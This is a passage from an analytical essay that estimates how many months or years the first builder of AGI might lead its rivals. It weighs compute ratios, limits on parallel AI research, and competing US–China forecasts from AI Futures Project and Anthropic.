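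The larger worry is that progress keeps accelerating, as better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, within a year. To extend the two-speed model to this case, suppose the leader's pace doubles every year and the follower gets each doubling a year after the leader. A follower that starts four months behind then reaches the leader's month-12 level eight months late, its month-24 level ten months late, and its month-36 level eleven months late. The lag approaches 12 months but never exceeds it, so in this model even a runaway leader is ahead by no more than the time its followers need to get equally useful AI researchers. But a year at such a pace would contain far more progress than a year does now, so the leader might do much more with it.

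### How many AI researchers a leader could use

A leader with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI researchers, but this might not speed up its progress, because research may not divide well among many workers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, makes this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. According to Trammell, more researchers help only if somebody can split the work into different useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

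AI research has two such limits. Experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any one of them faster. And a million AI researchers need plans that don't overlap, and ways to learn from one another's results. Better tools can raise both limits, and Trammell cites Anthropic's teams of cooperating AI agents as an example. Three outcomes follow:

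- If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research effort, progress feeds on itself, as in the simplest models.
- If they improve more slowly than the research effort but faster than AI itself, progress still feeds on itself, but the explosion comes more slowly.
- If they only keep ordinary growth going, automation raises the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

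The third outcome resembles the two-speed model with a constant pace, and the first resembles the version with a doubling every year.

A limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once would help followers reduce their lag. If the limit were 100,000, a leader with enough compute to run a million would do research no faster than a follower with enough to run 100,000. The leader's tenfold compute advantage would still allow it to do larger training runs.

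Trammell doesn't claim that AI research will hit the limit. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. Each copy could also become cleverer, which needs no division of labour. He says the question has barely been studied, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which suggests that Anthropic isn't close to the limit, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

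### Other ways in which AGI could differ

A leader may keep AGI to itself. Mantell and Stewart report that OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their models' strongest hacking capabilities to customers in special access programmes. If followers couldn't train on the outputs of the leader's model, the state project in the first table would get AGI five to eight months later, and the mid-sized company six to twelve months later. Followers also couldn't use the leader's AGI in their own research. But the delay would end once a competitor sold something as good, and rival labs, one to eight months behind, could each win customers by selling.

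AGI might also rest on a method that takes longer to work out than past ones, in which case nine months, the central estimate for a leader that discloses nothing, could be too short. Staff might also stop moving to rivals, since Trammell observes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start a competitor. But the leader's human employees would still know the outline of the method, and followers could use their own AI to work out the rest. A difficult method would delay rival labs most and would hardly delay a small group that is still waiting for compute.

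The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while the supply of AI chips has grown 2.5-fold. If a mid-sized company's compute grows only as fast as the supply, its gap with the leader doubles every year. A tenfold gap today would be eightyfold in three years, and without a teacher model the company would then need 26 to 51 months to build the leader's AGI, which is more than two years. If its compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year while it was catching up, the range would be 19 to 29 months. This widening gap is the most serious challenge to the estimates for mid-sized companies. The best counterargument is that the most capable model isn't always the largest. GPT-5, for example, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI doubted that GPT-6 would repeat this. A first AGI might also come from better methods in a run of moderate size.

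Followers can already use public models for their own research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, describes Chinese companies using American models to speed up their AI development. This supports the middle rows of the two-speed table. But leaders have better models and much more compute to run them on. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. Mid-sized companies fall in between, and nobody has published a figure for them.

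### Months or years: the forecasts for America and China

The most detailed forecasts of a lead are about two countries, the United States and China. The strongest argument for a lead of months is in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which accompanies the group's scenario *AI 2027* and expects China to stay three to six months behind through 2028. *Why America Wins* accepts that compute decides the race and that America has about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, against China's 15%. But America's chips are spread over many companies, and the race depends on how many chips one project can gather. If China put two-thirds of its chips into a single national effort, that effort would have 10% of the world's total, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%.

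In this account, methods can't open a large gap because they leak too easily between companies. Talent also matters little. In the group's model, AI makes the research workforce a thousand times larger, with each AI as good as the best human researchers, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because experiments still need chips.

Other evidence fits a lead of months. On Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 and by 39 in March 2026, according to Stanford's *AI Index* as reported by Fortune (2026). A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Votes on everyday questions may not reflect differences in difficult work, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. In testimony to the US House committee on China, Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or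 more".

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones only by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres abroad and distilling American models. If Washington closed these routes, it argues, America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a capability that American companies reached in 2028 would arrive in China in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the lead to compound, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and AI increasingly does this research itself. If the routes stay open, it expects China to be only a few months behind.

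The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and that even a hundredfold increase in its chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening.

Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, likens the company's position to religious dogma in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* and accuses it of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The forecast in Anthropic's paper also depends on policies that Washington has yet to carry out in full.

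Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from one number, the compute ratio. Putting each side's ratio into the cost formula, without a training run or a teacher, gives:

| Forecast | Compute ratio | Wait if the compute needed falls 10× a year | Wait if it falls 3× a year | Published lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1.5 to 2 | 2–4 months | 4–8 months | 3–6 months |
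| Anthropic | about 11 | 12 months | 26 months | 12–24 months |

Neither group derived its estimate of the lead this way, and the ratio of 11 compares two countries, while the other ratio compares two projects. Still, the formula comes close to both forecasts with the same assumptions about progress, so people who disagree about whether the lead would last months or years may disagree mainly about the chips.

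The argument that AGI would stay with its first builder for months depends most on how much compute a single follower can gather. So far China hasn't visibly pooled its chips, and its companies kept releasing rival models throughout 2026. A lag of three to six months still fit that year fairly well, which suggests that distillation and foreign chips had the effect that AI Futures Project expected from pooling.

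The argument that AGI would stay with its first builder for years depends most on whether the United States can enforce its limits on chip exports. AI Futures Project expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if controls are weak, and to last until 2035 or beyond if they are strong. A single export decision could greatly change how long the lead lasts. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

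Neither forecast covers the leader's American rivals, which already have comparable chips. The leader could be 24 months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of another American company.
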